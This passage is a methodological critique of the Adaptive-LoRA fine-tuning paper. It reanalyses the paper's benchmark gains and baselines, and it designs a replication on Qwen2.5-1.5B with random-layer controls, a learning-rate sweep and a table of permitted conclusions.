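The 0.5B result should carry almost no weight because neither fine-tuned model seems to have learned to answer the questions. On seven of the eight benchmarks, full-depth LoRA scored within three points of random guessing, and Adaptive-LoRA did little better.

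Most of the 3B gain comes from one benchmark, PIQA, where Adaptive-LoRA scored 73.8 and full-depth LoRA scored 60.6. Without PIQA, the average gain falls from 1.9 points to 0.3. The baseline's 60.6, at rank 16, is suspicious because full-depth LoRA scored 68.2, 76.0 and 74.2 on PIQA at ranks 4, 8 and 32. Its mathematics average was also lower at rank 16 (54.0) than at rank 8 (59.6) or rank 32 (58.5), so the rank-16 baseline may just have been a bad run.

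Zuo and colleagues list each method's best score at any rank for the 3B model, which is a useful check on this. By that measure, Adaptive-LoRA leads the best baseline by 0.2 points on seven commonsense benchmarks and by 0.4 on the eighth, where 0.2 points is one or two questions. It still leads by 1.8 to 2.8 points on the three mathematics benchmarks. The comparison is slightly unfair to Adaptive-LoRA, because the baselines had 12 runs to choose from and it had four. But the commonsense advantage on this model clearly depends on fixing the rank at 16.

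The three-seed appendix makes the method look more reliable but doesn't confirm the headline result. Mean gains are positive in all eight configurations, ranging from 0.17 to 1.57 points, but the appendix doesn't include the 1.5B model. It does include "Qwen-3B", with a mean gain of 1.50 points. That model's full-depth score averages 58.1, almost nine points below the figure in the main comparison, so the two experiments must differ in some way. The 95 per cent t-intervals for the mean gain are −0.2 to 0.5 points for the 8B model and −0.7 to 1.2 points for the 32B model, so both results are compatible with no gain.

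The paper's own repeats suggest that the benefit does not disappear with scale. "Qwen-7B" gained 1.5 points at rank 16, and LLaMA-13B gained 1.2 at rank 4. The small gains are both in the Qwen3 family, so the difference may come from the models' earlier training rather than their size.

Another appendix reports results for eight models with half their layers trained on 5,000 examples. All eight did better than full-depth LoRA, by 0.2 to 1.9 points. But the 1.5B model's gain was only 0.4 points, down from 2.2 with a different amount of data and number of layers, so the result needs repeating before anyone builds on it.

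On the larger models, Adaptive-LoRA roughly ties with full-depth LoRA while training about a third of the parameters, so the natural claim is efficiency. The missing comparison is full-depth LoRA at a lower rank. On Qwen3-32B, rank 16 in 20 layers and rank 5 in all 64 have the same layer-rank product, 320, and rank 5 may well tie too. The method saves little training time unless it leaves out early layers. When it selects layer 0, a training step runs only 1.08 to 1.13 times as fast as with full-depth LoRA.

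### The missing runs

A replication on Qwen2.5-1.5B could settle most of this. It would start with a pilot to find a learning rate for each of four arms:

- the eight highest-scoring layers at rank 16
- one random subset of eight layers at rank 16
- full-depth LoRA at rank 16
- full-depth LoRA with the same budget as the eight layers, using rank 5 in 16 layers and rank 4 in the other 12.

The last arm has a layer-rank product of 128, an exact match. All arms should keep α at twice the rank. Six learning rates from 0.00003 to 0.01, each about three times the one before, would include the original 0.0001 and extend well above it. This makes 4 × 6 = 24 runs, plus any needed to extend a grid whose best rate is at one end. The original training collection has about 170,000 examples, of which Zuo and colleagues used 10,000, so the researcher can choose the rates on unused examples and keep the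 benchmarks for the final test.

The second stage trains 19 random subsets, the targeted layers and the two full-depth arms with three new seeds each. This adds 22 × 3 = 66 runs, for a total of 90.

Zuo and colleagues report that fine-tuning takes 1.5 to 2 hours per run, so 90 runs would take 135 to 180 hours. Their timings for a 3B model suggest that these figures are for a single A100 GPU. If so, the 90 runs would take about a day and a half to two days on the four A100s they used, plus evaluation.

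The researcher should select the targeted layers once, using 250 inputs as in the original. The overlap between repeated selections on this model implies that two samples of only 30 inputs agree on about six of the eight layers. If the layers were reselected for each seed, some of the apparent seed noise would come from differences in the layers chosen.

### Where to save runs

The best way to save runs is to train each random subset with one seed instead of three, which cuts those runs from 57 to 19 and the total to 52. With the standard deviations assumed earlier (1.5 points between subsets and 0.8 between seeds), the standard error of the random average rises only from 0.36 to 0.39. The rank test would then use one targeted run, picked in advance.

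A researcher who only wants to know whether the targeted layers reach p = 0.05 can sometimes stop early. With 19 random subsets, the targeted layers have to beat every one, so p = 0.05 is out of reach as soon as one subset matches or beats them. But stopping there leaves no good estimate of the size of the gap, which matters more in a paper than the p-value.

Cutting the pilot's training data would save compute but could lead to the wrong learning rate, because the best rate depends on the length of training. Dropping the sweep for full-depth LoRA would also save compute, but it would leave that baseline untuned, which is the main reason to doubt the original result.

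A weakness of the plan is that only one of the random subsets gets its own sweep, and the other 18 reuse its rate. If the pilot finds different best rates for the targeted and random layers, every set should run at both rates, which adds about 20 runs at one seed each.

The 38 runs saved on seeds can pay for controls that the paper's own results make important:

| Extra arm | Pilot runs | Final runs |
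|---|---|---|
| First eight layers, at the targeted layers' rate | 0 | 3 |
| Full-depth LoRA in attention and MLP matrices | 6 | 3 |
| Full-depth LoRA with a penalty on weight changes, three strengths | 3 | 3 |

The total is then 70 runs, still fewer than the original 90. Measuring retention on every final model adds evaluation time but no training.

### What each result would permit

Before the final runs, the researcher should decide the largest gap that will count as a tie. Half a point would be reasonable here, provided the confidence interval is narrow enough to exclude larger gaps. In the table, "both" means full-depth LoRA at rank 16 and at the matched budget, each at its best learning rate.

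| Targeted layers against 19 random subsets | Targeted layers against full-depth LoRA | Permitted conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Beat all 19 | Beat both | The scores found good layers, and training them gives a higher score than full-depth LoRA |
| Beat all 19 | Tie at rank 16, win at the matched budget | The scores found good layers, and the method saves parameters without raising accuracy |
| Beat all 19 | Lose to both | The scores contain useful information, but full-depth LoRA is the better method |
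| Rank near the middle | Beat both, as do most random subsets | Training fewer layers helps, and the scoring step is unnecessary |
| Rank near the middle | Tie with both | Selection has no demonstrated benefit, and low-rank LoRA in every layer does as well |
| Rank near the bottom | Any result | The scores choose worse layers than chance does |

If Adaptive-LoRA beats full-depth LoRA at a learning rate of 0.0001 but full-depth LoRA matches it at a higher rate, the reported gain came from the learning rate, regardless of how Adaptive-LoRA compares with the random subsets. If training the first eight layers works as well as training the targeted ones, the results support only a weaker claim about location, that it helps to train early layers, which can be chosen without ablation.

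*Beyond Static Snapshots* (2026) chose eight of 36 layers in Qwen2.5-3B by probing activations for a scheduling task. The selected layers reached 39.8 per cent (± 3.5), and random layers reached 40.7 (± 2.6). The paper keeps the selection step because it adds negligible overhead, but explicitly doesn't claim it as a contribution. That is the right reading of a tie, although intervals this wide could hide a difference of a few points.

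*AQLoRA* (2026), a recipe for fast fine-tuning of compressed models, is an example of the bottom row. Randomly chosen layers beat layers chosen by weight-density ranking in all four comparisons, by 0.2 to 1.1 points. Adapting every layer beat adapting 70 per cent of them by 0.7 points, so the recipe's high-quality setting drops layer selection.

The researcher should fill in the table separately for accuracy and retention, because the answers can differ, as they did for Pang and colleagues.

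Any conclusion would apply only to supervised fine-tuning. *Not How Many, But Which* (2026) compared equally large subsets of the parameters inside LoRA adapters and found that most subsets learned well in supervised training, where successive gradients point in similar directions. Under reinforcement learning, the gradients were noisier and the choice of subset mattered much more. A tie on commonsense questions would therefore be unsurprising and wouldn't rule out a benefit from selecting layers in reinforcement learning.
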